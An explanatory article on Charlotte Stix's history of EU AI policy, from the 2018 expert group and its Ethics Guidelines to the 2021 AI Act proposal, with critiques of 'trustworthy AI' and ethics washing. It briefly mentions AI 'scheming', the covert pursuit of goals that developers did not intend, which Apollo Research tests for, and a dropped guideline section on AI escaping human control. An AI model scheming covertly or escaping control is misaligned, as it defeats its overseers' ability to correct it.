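# Charlotte Stix's history of EU AI governance, from the High-Level Expert Group to the AI Act

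## The chapter, its author and the events it covers

*The ghost of AI governance past, present and future* (2022) is a book chapter by the policy researcher Charlotte Stix on how the European Union (EU) came to regulate artificial intelligence. Stix argues that the EU built a coherent policy around "trustworthy AI", the central idea of ethics guidelines that a group of outside experts wrote for the European Commission. She says this policy led to the Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 and offers a third way of governing AI, alongside those of the United States and China.

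Stix released the chapter as a preprint in July 2021, three months after the Commission published its draft. It then became part of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. Chapters went online one at a time as they passed review, starting in 2022, according to the catalogue entry in Princeton University Library's *The Oxford handbook of AI governance* (2022), so bibliographies tend to give 2022 as the chapter's year. The editors held an online launch for the complete book on 22 April 2024, advertised in Purdue University's *Virtual Book Launch* (2024). Booksellers give different dates for the hardback. Bookwire's *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024) lists April 2024, while Schweitzer Online's *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024) lists 17 October. An Indian edition followed in October 2025, and the contents list in Oxford University Press' *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*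 (2025) places Stix's chapter 46th of 49, in the section on international politics.

The most important of these dates for judging the argument is July 2021, when Stix released the preprint. The AI Act was then a proposal that neither the European Parliament nor the national governments had amended, and ChatGPT would not be released for more than a year.

### Charlotte Stix

Stix studied philosophy in London and first worked on AI policy at the Commission. According to the CV in European Forum Alpbach's *Charlotte Stix*, she was a programme officer in 2017 and 2018 in the AI and Robotics Unit of DG Connect, the Commission's department for digital policy. She oversaw €18 million of projects there and contributed to the EU-wide AI strategy, according to DigiChina's *Charlotte Stix*, a profile on the site of a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. She then moved to the Leverhulme Centre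 for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, advised the Canadian company Element AI on Europe, and put together a newsletter on European AI policy.

Her next job, coordinating the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), ties her most closely to the events in the chapter. The Commission had appointed the group's 52 experts in 2018 to advise on its AI strategy. By the time of INFORMATIK 2021's profile, *Charlotte Stix*, she had left that job and was a doctoral researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, working on the ethical, policy and regulatory problems of AI.

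She has since moved into AI safety. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists her as Chief Governance Officer of the company, which tests advanced AI systems for "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend. In June 2026, the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to advise on enforcing the AI Act, the law whose origins she described. The Commission lists Stix as a member of the panel.

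Stix writes about a process she helped to run. She worked in the Commission's AI unit when the Commission wrote its 2018 strategy, and she later coordinated the group whose guidelines are central to her history. She was open about this, and the contributor list in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance, Table of Contents* identifies her as the group's coordinator. Her position gives her good knowledge of the order of events and what officials meant by them, but it is a weaker basis for her judgement that the process was coherent as a whole, because people who have worked on a policy have reason to see a plan in it.

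### From the 2017 resolution to the 2021 proposal

Three institutions make most EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, each amend the proposal and must then adopt an identical text. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies in every member state without further national legislation. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) traces this rule to Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

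The European Parliament cannot propose legislation itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so. It did this in February 2017 with a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a survey, lists the resolution among the prominent early steps. Members wanted the Commission to settle who pays when a robot causes damage. They also suggested a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which drew much of the attention but was never adopted. The EU already had some law relevant to AI by then. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to object to certain uses of their data (Article 21) and restricts decisions based solely on automated processing (Article 22).

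In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an independent body that advises the Commission's president, issued a statement on AI, robotics and autonomous systems. The group proposed ethical principles drawn from European values. In her earlier overview, *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021), Stix highlighted the statement's suggestion that future technology might call for new rights, including a right to meaningful human contact and a right not to be "profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged".

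Twenty-five European countries signed a declaration of cooperation on AI in April 2018, promising to work together on both competitiveness and rules. On 25 April the Commission published its AI strategy, which aimed to raise investment in AI and its use, prepare for changes in work and education, and secure a suitable ethical and legal framework. The Commission appointed the AI HLEG in June to help carry out the strategy. In December 2018 it added a Coordinated Plan, which gave the member states a common framework for their national AI strategies.

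The Ethics Guidelines followed in April 2019, and the next major step was the White Paper on AI of February 2020. An EU white paper sets out options for action and invites comment before the Commission drafts anything binding. The Commission suggested mandatory requirements for high-risk uses of AI and measures to build up European research and industry. According to the European Commission, more than 1,900 people joined an online assembly in October 2020 to discuss the results of the public consultation. On 21 April 2021 the Commission published the proposal for an AI Act together with a revised Coordinated Plan. The proposal is the last major event that Stix's chapter covers.

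### How the expert group worked

The Commission chose the members through an open call. Sabine Köszegi, one of the 52, recounts that DG Connect ran the selection in spring 2018. The members came from universities, companies and civil society, and critics later questioned how independent the group was. Its tasks included helping the Commission to prepare "legislative proposals and policy initiatives", according to the Commission's register of expert groups, whose entry is reproduced in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). That phrase shows that the mandate went beyond ethics, but it is weak evidence that the Commission already had an AI law in mind, because the register uses it for many expert groups.

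The experts had until the end of 2018 to draft ethics guidelines and until mid-2019 to write policy recommendations, according to the announcement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial intelligence*. They first met on 27 June 2018, when Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, became chair and the members split into two working groups, one for each task. In *First workshop of the High-Level Expert Group on AI*, Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI, reported that the members wanted simple, practical guidelines that reflected a distinctly European approach.

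Outsiders took part through the European AI Alliance, an online forum that the Commission opened on the day it appointed the experts. Anyone could join, and membership grew to more than 4,000. The group published a draft of the guidelines in December 2018, collected comments on it, and released the final version in April 2019. The Commission says that Alliance members gave detailed feedback on the guidelines, and that the forum's papers and discussions helped define the group's other work. It does not say which comments changed which passages, so we can't judge the forum's influence from its size.

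The group produced four documents, beginning with the Ethics Guidelines. The second, the *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, came out on 26 June 2019, when the group also began to pilot the checklist at the back of the guidelines, as Inside Privacy's *Two New Developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* reported. Its 33 recommendations are meant for the EU institutions and national governments, whereas the guidelines are meant for those who build and use AI. The European Commission's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* summarises the recommendations and describes the roles of those governments as participants in the data economy, buyers of trustworthy systems and setters of standards for good governance.

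The group presented its results that June to some 500 Alliance members at a first assembly, after which the Commission extended its mandate by a year. The group spent most of the extra time on the checklist. According to the European Commission's *News from the AI HLEG*, members planned 50 in-depth interviews with organisations applying the guidelines in different sectors, to learn where the questions were hard to answer in practice. More than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot as a whole, according to the Commission's *AI HLEG*. On 17 July 2020 the group presented the revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), as a document and a prototype web tool. Developers use it to assess their own systems and do not have to show anyone their answers. The group's fourth document, from the same month, applies the 2019 recommendations to the public sector, to healthcare, and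 to manufacturing and the Internet of Things. The group's mandate then ended, nine months before the Commission published its draft law.

### The Ethics Guidelines

The AI HLEG defined trustworthy AI by three components in its Ethics Guidelines, which are not legally binding. Such AI is lawful, complying with all applicable law; ethical, respecting ethical principles and values; and robust, both technically and in its social setting, because a system can do harm even when its makers mean well. The group focused on the second and third components because it assumed that developers would obey existing law.

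The group derived four principles from the fundamental rights in the EU treaties and the EU Charter: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability means that people should be able to learn what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it produced a given result. The experts acknowledged that the principles can conflict, as when predictive policing may prevent some harm while intruding on liberty and privacy. They did not rank the principles, but asked developers to reason about the trade-offs and document them.

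Principles at this level give an engineer little to work with, so the group turned them into seven key requirements, which should hold over a system's whole life. The names below follow Wahl (2020), in *AI High-Level Expert Group Publishes Ethics Checklist*:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed choices about the system, and someone can step in or override it.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system withstands attack, gives accurate and reproducible results, and has a fallback when something fails.
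- Privacy and data governance: the developer protects personal data and controls its quality and who has access to it.
- Transparency: others can trace how the system reached its output, and users know that they are dealing with a machine.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the developer works to avoid unfair bias and makes the system accessible to people with different abilities.
- Environmental and societal well-being: the developer considers energy use and the effects on society and democracy.
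- Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people whom it harms can obtain redress.

The assessment list breaks each requirement down into questions that a team can ask itself during design and use. The guidelines thus move from rights to principles, then to requirements, and finally to a checklist.

### The risk tiers of the 2021 proposal

The Commission's 2021 draft law sorted AI systems by the risk of their use and set duties for each tier, whereas the Ethics Guidelines had applied the same seven requirements to every system.

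The top category covered practices that the Commission wanted to ban as an unacceptable risk. These included manipulating people subliminally, or exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm. They also included "social scoring" by public authorities, which means rating people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. The Commission also wanted to ban police use of live facial recognition and other real-time biometric identification in public spaces, with exceptions such as searching for a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack.

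Most of the draft's text concerned the next tier, high-risk systems. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed outside approval under EU law, such as a medical device or a machine, or if it served one of the purposes listed in an annex. The annex covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts. A program that ranked job applicants, for example, would be high-risk whatever technique it used.

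The provider of such a system would have to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, give users adequate information, allow for human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system would have to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it met these obligations, before it reached the market. For most uses in the annex, the provider would do this check itself. The provider would also have to keep monitoring the system's performance after the sale.

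The draft's next tier down, limited risk, required only disclosure. People would have to be told if they were talking to a chatbot, if a system was reading their emotions, or if a realistic image or video was artificial. Everything else, from spam filters to video games, counted as minimal risk and had no new obligations, though the Commission encouraged voluntary codes of conduct. The most serious breaches of the rules would carry fines of up to €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher.

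The draft set a system's tier by its purpose, so it had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie today's chatbots. Parliament and the Council added rules for these models during negotiations. The final AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, three years after Stix's preprint.

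## Stix's case that the EU's AI policy was coherent

In her Oxford chapter, Stix argues that the EU's many measures on AI form a coherent policy. She begins with the policy documents that led to the 2021 proposal for the AI Act. She then discusses digital sovereignty, the EU's aim to control the technology, data and infrastructure it depends on, and ends with considerations for governing AI well in future. Her journal articles from 2021 and 2022 provide much of the reasoning behind her argument, as well as some of the better reasons to doubt it.

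### A chain of documents that ended in regulation

According to a machine-written summary of Stix's chapter, she holds that the EU became the global leader in regulating AI by taking up trustworthy AI early and using it to guide its other policies. She cites the sequence of documents from Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics to the 2021 proposal, and infers that they were strategically aligned steps in a policy the EU had begun years earlier.

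The best evidence that the policy was coherent is that the Commission announced its aim before it had the means to carry it out. In the April 2018 strategy, which Stix quotes in *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem*, the Commission wrote that AI needed a framework that promoted innovation and respected fundamental rights and principles such as accountability and transparency. *Artificial intelligence by any other name* (2022) explains that the Commission then set up the AI HLEG to fulfil part of that commitment. The White Paper and the 2021 proposal followed. The early written commitment suggests that officials did not merely notice a common theme afterwards.

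The governments of Czechia, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands also used the EU's concept of trustworthy AI in their own strategies or policy documents. Stix doesn't find this surprising, since many countries had no complete AI strategy at the time and the EU had asked them to take a similar approach.

The documents are good evidence that the Commission pursued much the same aims from 2018 onwards, but much weaker evidence of a plan that went back to 2017. Parliament's most distinctive ideas in 2017 concerned liability for damage and a legal status for robots, and the Commission took up neither in its 2021 proposal. The law's design also had other sources. Stix notes that its risk-based approach builds on earlier ones, such as the one in the German national AI strategy.

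### Digital sovereignty

The middle of the chapter covers cloud services, computing power, foreign investment and the trustworthiness of AI systems. Stix treats all four as parts of a single drive for digital sovereignty, although the first three sound like industrial policy and the last like consumer protection. The EU pursued this sovereignty through both regulation and infrastructure.

Suppose a European hospital uses diagnostic software from a foreign company, which runs it on a foreign cloud service. Regulation lets the EU set requirements that the software must meet before the hospital can buy it. But regulation is little help if the cloud provider withdraws its service or a foreign government demands access to the data. European cloud services and supercomputers would reduce this dependence on foreign providers. Screening foreign investment addresses the risk that a foreign buyer will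 acquire the European company that could have offered an alternative.

The EU had instruments of each kind by the time Stix released her preprint. France and Germany had launched Gaia-X, a project for common rules on cloud services and data sharing. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which the EU set up in 2018, was buying supercomputers with the participating countries. A regulation on foreign investment, which has applied in full since October 2020, lets governments consider how a purchase would affect critical technologies, including AI. Each of the 27 governments still decides whether to block a purchase, so the EU coordinates national policies in this area rather than setting a single one.

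The EU also had an economic motive. *Artificial intelligence in the European Union* (Ulnicane, 2022) describes the EU's early worry about lagging behind North America and Asia, and gives investment figures for 2016. The Commission hoped trustworthy AI would help with this too. In a 2019 communication that Stix cites, it expected its approach to strengthen Europe's reputation for safe, reliable and ethical products.

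This hope connects the two parts of Stix's argument. If buyers prefer trustworthy systems, strict rules both protect citizens and help European companies, so ethics and industrial policy support each other. The two can conflict if buyers mostly care about price and performance. The Commission's communication shows that officials expected buyers to prefer trustworthy systems and saw the policies as compatible, but it doesn't show whether buyers would behave that way.

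### Projects, standards and a European agency

The summary of Stix's chapter lists AI "megaprojects", EU agencies for AI, and standardisation as possibilities for the future. Megaprojects extend the argument about infrastructure, because they let countries pool money and computing power that few could supply alone.

The argument about regulation extends to standardisation. The 2021 proposal required, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and an engineer needs to know what that means for a particular product. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that supports a law, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with that law. Stix observed in late 2022 that no matching standards existed yet. But international standards committees had started to work on trustworthiness, which she took as a sign that some of the EU's thinking had reached them.

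Stix wrote most about the possible agency. Parliament had asked for one in 2017 and again in 2019, but the 2021 proposal provided only for a European AI Board to coordinate national authorities. In *Foundations for the Future* (2021), Stix wrote that the EU might well create an agency within ten years. She thought researchers should consider its design in advance, because institutions are hard to change once they exist and their structure limits what later governments can do with them. She compared four roles the agency could take.

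| Role | What the agency would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Help national authorities and assessment bodies to apply the AI law consistently | With 27 members it may react slowly, and it could duplicate the Commission's work |
| Analyser | Collect data and give advice, such as where the EU needs more bodies to assess high-risk systems | Those who supply the data or choose the questions can influence the findings |
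| Developer | Propose new uses of AI for the high-risk list as the technology changes | It needs independence from current politics, but also enough standing for officials to act on its proposals |
| Investigator | Check that outside assessment bodies all apply equally high standards | Its value depends on whether it can demand internal documents |

Stix does not recommend any one of these, and she expects that real institutions would combine several. Her discussion of the developer role bears on the coherence of EU policy, because the Commission had studied the risks of AI, supported the AI HLEG and drafted the law. She accepts that keeping this work in one institution gives a policy continuity, but she would give a developer more independence, so that its suggestions are "not only wanted but also needed". An institution that writes a whole policy can make it coherent, but it may also overlook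 its own mistakes.

An agency would also need its own technical capacity. If its staff cannot test AI systems, they have to rely on technology companies to tell them what is possible, and those companies gain influence over the rules. Stix suggests giving the agency access to computing power, data and testing facilities, along with permanent staff from technical, legal and social-science backgrounds. Outside panels such as the AI HLEG can help, but only if the staff know enough to ask them good questions. This reasoning resembles the argument for digital sovereignty, applied to a regulator instead of the EU.

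Stix is more cautious about international institutions. Countries that agree on AI policy can gain influence by working together. But if most of them are Western, they may drown out other regions' concerns, and countries outside the group may feel forced to join even when its policies do not suit them.

### Why the Ethics Guidelines reached policy

Many companies, governments and researchers published ethical principles for AI in the late 2010s, but few of these visibly affected government policy. Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, treats the Ethics Guidelines as an exception and tries to learn from them. She looks for traceable effects, such as a policy text that refers to a specific principle or a measure that builds on a recommendation. In her account, the guidelines influenced the political agenda of Ursula von der Leyen, who became Commission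 president in 2019, and their seven key requirements formed the basis for the planned obligations on high-risk systems. The article came out two months before the 2021 proposal, so her only evidence for those obligations was the set of options in the White Paper.

Stix allows that it may have been too soon to judge the other principles, since most were less than two years old. She also thinks many of them had avoidable weaknesses. Writing principles means condensing complicated ethical theories into a short list and balancing the ideal outcome against one that a government can achieve. In her article, she makes three propositions about the process of writing principles and leaves aside what they should contain.

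Stix says authors should begin with a "landscape assessment" of what the technology can do, what the public and policymakers understand about it, and which laws already apply. For example, the principle that AI should not unduly influence human agency is too broad to guide a law, but an assessment could give legislators findings to work with. It might show that no tool can reliably detect all artificial audio and video, that few people know how convincing these have become, and that California already requires online bots to identify themselves but does not cover everything an AI system produces.

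Stix's cautionary example is a task force that New York City created after a 2017 bill to review the city's use of automated decisions. Critics found its recommendations weak, partly because it lacked the resources for a proper assessment. A critical report by the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued that such bodies must receive all the information they need. She describes no comparable assessment by the AI HLEG, so this proposition goes beyond the group's method and cannot explain its success.

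The next proposition, broad participation with feedback from different sectors, does come from the AI HLEG. Its members ranged from machine learning researchers to trade unionists, and it asked for comments on a draft. Most groups that write principles ask for comments before they start, if at all. Stix explains that this often goes badly because outsiders don't know what information would be useful, so they send general remarks, and the group doesn't yet know what to ask, so its questions are too broad. A draft gives both sides something specific to discuss.

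The pilot of the assessment list gave the AI HLEG a second round of feedback after publication, through interviews and surveys of technical and non-technical respondents. Stix values such testing because people can agree on a word but mean different things by it, and these disagreements tend to stay hidden until someone has to put the principle into practice. She cites a study in which more than 81% of the AI principles documents it reviewed included recommendations on safety and security, but people differ over how much risk is acceptable. Computer scientists likewise borrow legal terms about fairness without always using them as lawyers do.

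Stix does not regard the High-Level Expert Group's membership as a model. Critics objected that industry had too many seats and civil society and ethicists too few. She suggests that the Commission could appoint organisations such as the European Network Against Racism directly, rather than wait for them to answer an open call. She also thinks that the people whom AI is most likely to harm should have an outsized say.

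Her last proposition is that authors should supply the means to carry out their principles. The AI HLEG included methods for meeting its seven key requirements. Some were technical, such as testing systems and researching how to explain their decisions. Others were for managers and governments, including certification, standards, regulation and more diverse hiring. Stix adds other options, including "red teams" that attack a system to find its weaknesses, and records that allow outsiders to audit it. Principles can also affect public spending. For example, a principle about protecting the environment could come with a recommendation to fund research on algorithms that need less computation.

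All three propositions are sensible advice, but one successful case can't show that they caused the success. Stix mentions that Australia and New Zealand also asked for comments on draft principles, but she does not examine whether those consultations had a similar effect on policy. Apart from its methods, the AI HLEG had the advantage of advising the Commission, whose officials needed material for the legal framework they had promised. A group with equally good methods but no such connection might have had far less influence.

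### Doubts about the word "trustworthy"

By December 2022, when she published *Artificial intelligence by any other name*, Stix had become concerned about the central term itself. She still thought that the EU's definition was clear. Governments, companies and researchers had also used "ethical AI", "AI for good", "beneficial AI" and "responsible AI", but she considered the EU the only governmental actor to have defined its preferred term through identifiable and verifiable requirements. Her objection was to the word "trustworthy", in which Stix finds at least five meanings:

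- People trust the technology to work properly and safely.
- The technology deserves the trust of those who use or encounter it.
- Those people see it as trustworthy.
- They experience it as trustworthy.
- It deserves the trust of everyone.

People can easily trust an AI system more or less than it deserves. A friendly chatbot may win people's trust and then give them bad medical advice, while a carefully tested system may get very little of the trust it deserves. Stix points out that we don't usually call an aeroplane trustworthy. We board it because it has passed safety tests, and if we trust anyone, it is the people and institutions behind those tests. We talk of trust mainly when we cannot be sure of someone's intentions. Using the word for a machine may suggest that it has hidden intentions, and that we should accept it without the evidence we could otherwise demand. She adds, more speculatively,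 that the term could make the system seem responsible for its behaviour and draw attention away from its developers.

Even people close to the AI HLEG had trouble with the word "trustworthiness". The 2021 proposal's ban on social scoring referred to evaluating the "trustworthiness" of people, and ALLAI, an organisation founded by three AI HLEG members, called the word vague in that context. Stix asks why anyone would use trustworthiness to evaluate a technology if we can't measure it in a person.

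She also worries that companies can market a product as trustworthy AI even if it meets none of the AI HLEG's requirements, because no law governs the use of the term. This would be a form of ethics washing, the use of ethical language to look responsible while avoiding binding rules. Stix suggests writing "trustworthy AI™" for the original definition, to distinguish it from the phrase's other current meanings.

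The term "trustworthy AI" had already lost much of its content as it spread. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) used it in its 2019 recommendation on AI, which matched many but not all of the AI HLEG's requirements. The G20 then referred to the OECD's principles without defining the term itself. In 2021, the EU and the United States declared in a joint statement that they intended to develop trustworthy AI, citing the OECD's recommendation but not the AI HLEG's Ethics Guidelines.

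Stix also compared American policy documents from before and after December 2018, when the AI HLEG published its draft guidelines. She found no version of "trustworthy AI" in any of the earlier ones, which included government reports on AI and the economy, a 2017 bill on the future of AI, and a national security strategy. From 2019 the term appears in several documents, including the interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an updated national research plan, and a plan for technical standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Trump later issued an executive order with "trustworthy artificial intelligence" in its title.

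The change was uneven. Stix found no version of the term in two documents published after the final Ethics Guidelines. The executive order does not explain the phrase in its title, and NIST's plan, which refers to "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI, overlaps with only part of the EU's definition.

Stix calls her review preliminary and warns that it cannot show that the EU caused the change. American officials may have chosen the term independently, since many similar ones were in use, or taken it from the OECD's recommendation, which the United States had endorsed. Stix does credit the EU with some soft power, but only over how other governments described the AI they wanted. Those governments did not adopt the requirements that gave the term its meaning in the EU.

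## How far the expert group's ethics work shaped the law

Stix's history of EU policy depends partly on how much the AI HLEG influenced the 2021 proposal. Some of the group's members believed that industry had weakened the Ethics Guidelines before anyone could build on them. The proposal also had other sources, which might explain much of it even without the guidelines.

### The charge of ethics washing

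The group's best-known internal critic was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. In an April 2019 newspaper article, abridged in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He objected, as Stix later did, to calling machines trustworthy, and thought the ethics debate served as decoration for a large investment strategy. Yet he considered the guidelines the best in the world, because the United States and China had nothing comparable.

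Metzinger's main complaint concerned "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. *No red lines*, by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, recounts that he was assigned to define them with Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. After several workshops, the two proposed limits on research into autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry representatives then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines". Neither it nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text, which refers to "concerns" and "tensions" instead. Three weeks before the guidelines were published, Metzinger had already described them as "strongly industry-dominated" in *AI at the service of society* (2019), his slides for a European Parliament event.

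By Klöver and Fanta's count, 23 of the 52 experts came from companies, and lobbying associations brought the industry total to 26, half the group. Only four were experts in ethics, and ten came from organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, also said that industry participants had played down the risks of AI and got the term "red lines" removed. The head of Digitaleurope, the trade association that Pachl held chiefly responsible, declined to comment, so this account of industry's role comes only from members who lost the argument. But a member's account in DataEthics' *A human-centric approach to AI* confirms that the group considered red lines from the start and ended up with "critical concerns" in very general terms, which it meant to return to in later work.

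Not every deletion was due to industry. Metzinger also wanted a section on long-term risks, such as AI that becomes conscious or escapes human control. Two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed, and it was reduced to a footnote.

Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who, like Stix, coordinated the group for the Commission, has written its fullest defence. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019) points out that the group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no set of members could impose its views on the others. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but no one, including Metzinger, did so.

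This defence is weaker than it sounds. The first page of the guidelines states that members do not necessarily agree with every statement, and some may have signed only because they preferred this text to none. Seeking consensus also favours members who want something removed. Industry could not write the guidelines alone, but with half the seats it could delay agreement on a phrase it disliked.

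Smuha's points about the content are stronger. Under the final text, some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and developers who can find no ethically acceptable trade-off should not go ahead with the system in that form. The group therefore kept the principle that some things are not negotiable but dropped the list of them, which would have been far more useful to a legislator.

The evidence, however, is against the charge that the group's ethics work was a way to avoid binding rules. People who commented on the December 2018 draft raised this charge, and the group responded with a small legal task force. The task force separated "lawful" from "ethical" in the definition of trustworthy AI and made clear that the guidelines should not replace or discourage regulation. In its June 2019 policy recommendations, the group called on the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns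 and to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems with a significant impact on people's lives. A group that existed to prevent regulation is unlikely to have recommended this. The ethics work did cause some delay, because the group suspended its talks on regulation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines.

### Veale's critique and the fate of the red lines

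Some members, including Metzinger and Fanny Hidvegi of the digital rights organisation Access Now, publicly criticised the policy recommendations too. Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) reported that the group wanted to ban the scoring of citizens and limit mass surveillance, but that much of the document merely called for further study. Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* acknowledged some progress but asked for concrete policies instead of the promotion of "so-called 'trustworthy AI'".

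In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, the legal scholar Michael Veale (2020) criticized how the group framed the problems, whose expertise it drew on, and its neglect of power and infrastructure in the digital economy. For instance, a rule that a particular system must be accurate and well documented does nothing about a few companies owning the data and computers on which many systems depend. The objection applies equally to the Commission's 2021 proposal, which also regulated AI one system at a time. More independent experts might have noticed the problem that both the group and the Commission missed.

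The red lines lasted longer than Metzinger's article suggested. A draft of the Commission's White Paper, leaked in January 2020, included a five-year moratorium on facial recognition in public spaces. The published version, according to MIT Technology Review, called only for a "broad European debate". Veale was disappointed but not surprised, since the Commission often takes more extreme positions in early drafts as a tactic. Two ethicists from the AI HLEG complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

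Fourteen months after the White Paper, the Commission proposed bans, which it described as "clear red-lines". Of the four limits that Metzinger and Bergmann had drafted, those on social scoring and facial recognition became partial bans. Police could still use live facial recognition to find people suspected of offences punishable by at least three years in prison, usually with prior authorisation from a judge or independent authority. The limit on concealed AI became a disclosure requirement. Autonomous weapons fell outside the proposal because the Commission excluded systems for exclusively military purposes.

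Metzinger was therefore right that the guidelines had lost their firmest content, but that content did eventually enter the law. He never opposed the EU's overall direction, and in an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), published three months after the proposal, he called the basic European idea exactly right.

### The seven requirements and the 2021 proposal

The bans were a small part of the proposal. The obligations for high-risk systems are linked much more closely to the guidelines than the bans are, as Stix had argued before the proposal came out. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, which accompanied the draft law, describes these obligations as "derived from the Ethics Guidelines". The technical obligations are in Articles 9 to 15.

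| Key requirement | Articles | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 | Oversight became a duty, but protecting people's autonomy more widely did not |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | Carried over almost complete |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Data quality became a duty; privacy stayed with existing data protection law |
| Transparency | 11, 12, 13 | Narrowed to technical documents, logs and instructions for the organisation using the system |
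| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10, part of 15 | Narrowed to controls on bias; accessibility, consultation and diverse teams left to voluntary codes |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Environmental sustainability left to voluntary codes; no duty on wider social effects |
| Accountability | 9, 11, 12 | Narrowed to risk management and records that authorities can inspect; redress left to other laws |

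ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #3b* reaches a similar result. It lists six elements as missing: human autonomy, privacy, explainability, non-discrimination, environmental well-being and societal well-being.

The Commission left out environmental and social well-being because it considered them too vague for a legal act and too difficult to put into practice. It left out privacy because the General Data Protection Regulation already covered it, and redress because officials planned to deal with it in a separate initiative on liability.

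The Commission and ALLAI disagree about whether the proposal put the expert group's non-discrimination requirement into effect. The Commission says it did, through the rules on data and data governance in Article 10. But those rules mainly govern what goes into a system. Training data can be accurate and complete and still record years of unfair decisions, which the system then learns to repeat. Separate EU laws prohibit discrimination, so victims have some protection, but ALLAI has good grounds for saying that the proposal did not carry over the requirement in full.

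### Rival explanations

A match in content cannot prove that the guidelines caused the obligations, because officials could have arrived at a similar list without the AI HLEG. Many other organisations had published similar principles by 2021, and the Commission observed that its obligations were consistent with other international recommendations and already normal practice for many careful companies.

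The Commission's statement that it derived the obligations from the guidelines is better evidence, although officials also had reason to stress the link, since it let them present the law as the product of broad consultation. The Commission also went through the group's principles and gave reasons for rejecting some of them. This is stronger evidence still, because it suggests that officials worked from the list and did not merely cite it afterwards.

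None of this explains why the EU chose a law, since the guidelines could also have supplied the content of a voluntary scheme. The Commission considered a voluntary label for trustworthy AI, and its officials attached the same five sets of requirements to the label as to the binding law: data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness.

A more obvious source of the decision to legislate is a promise Ursula von der Leyen made in July 2019, as incoming Commission president, to put forward legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office. She had only a White Paper by that deadline, but the Commission presented the 2021 proposal as fulfilling her promise. Stix believes the guidelines influenced the promise. They may have, since they were published three months before it, but the timing alone does not establish this.

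Parliament added pressure in October 2020 with resolutions on ethics, liability and copyright. The ethics resolution contained the full text of a possible regulation, and von der Leyen had made a political commitment about how the Commission would respond to such requests. Parliament's requirements for high-risk AI included human oversight, safety, transparency, non-discrimination, privacy, environmental sustainability and redress. This list closely resembles the group's, so the guidelines may also have reached the law through Parliament. But the Commission rejected several of the same requirements when Parliament proposed them, so neither the group nor Parliament had the final say.

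The AI Act took its legal structure from EU product regulation. For decades the EU has regulated products such as toys, machinery and medical devices by setting essential requirements, leaving the details to technical standards, and having manufacturers demonstrate compliance before they sell anything. The Commission adopted this template, including the CE mark and separate duties for importers and distributors. Some of the Act's requirements also came from product regulation. Makers of medical devices already had to manage risks and keep technical documentation, so Articles 9 and 11 would probably have looked much the same without any ethics guidelines.

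Germany is a more likely source for the law's tiers of risk, which did not come from the guidelines either. Its Data Ethics Commission had proposed five levels of risk, from systems that need no special rules to ones that governments should ban. After the commission reported, DataEthics' *German Commission* (2019) praised the country as ahead of others in data ethics. Many companies also wanted to limit the law's reach. In the public consultation on the White Paper, 42.5% of respondents supported confining new requirements to high-risk uses and 30.6% had doubts, while most civil society organisations that expressed a view were opposed.

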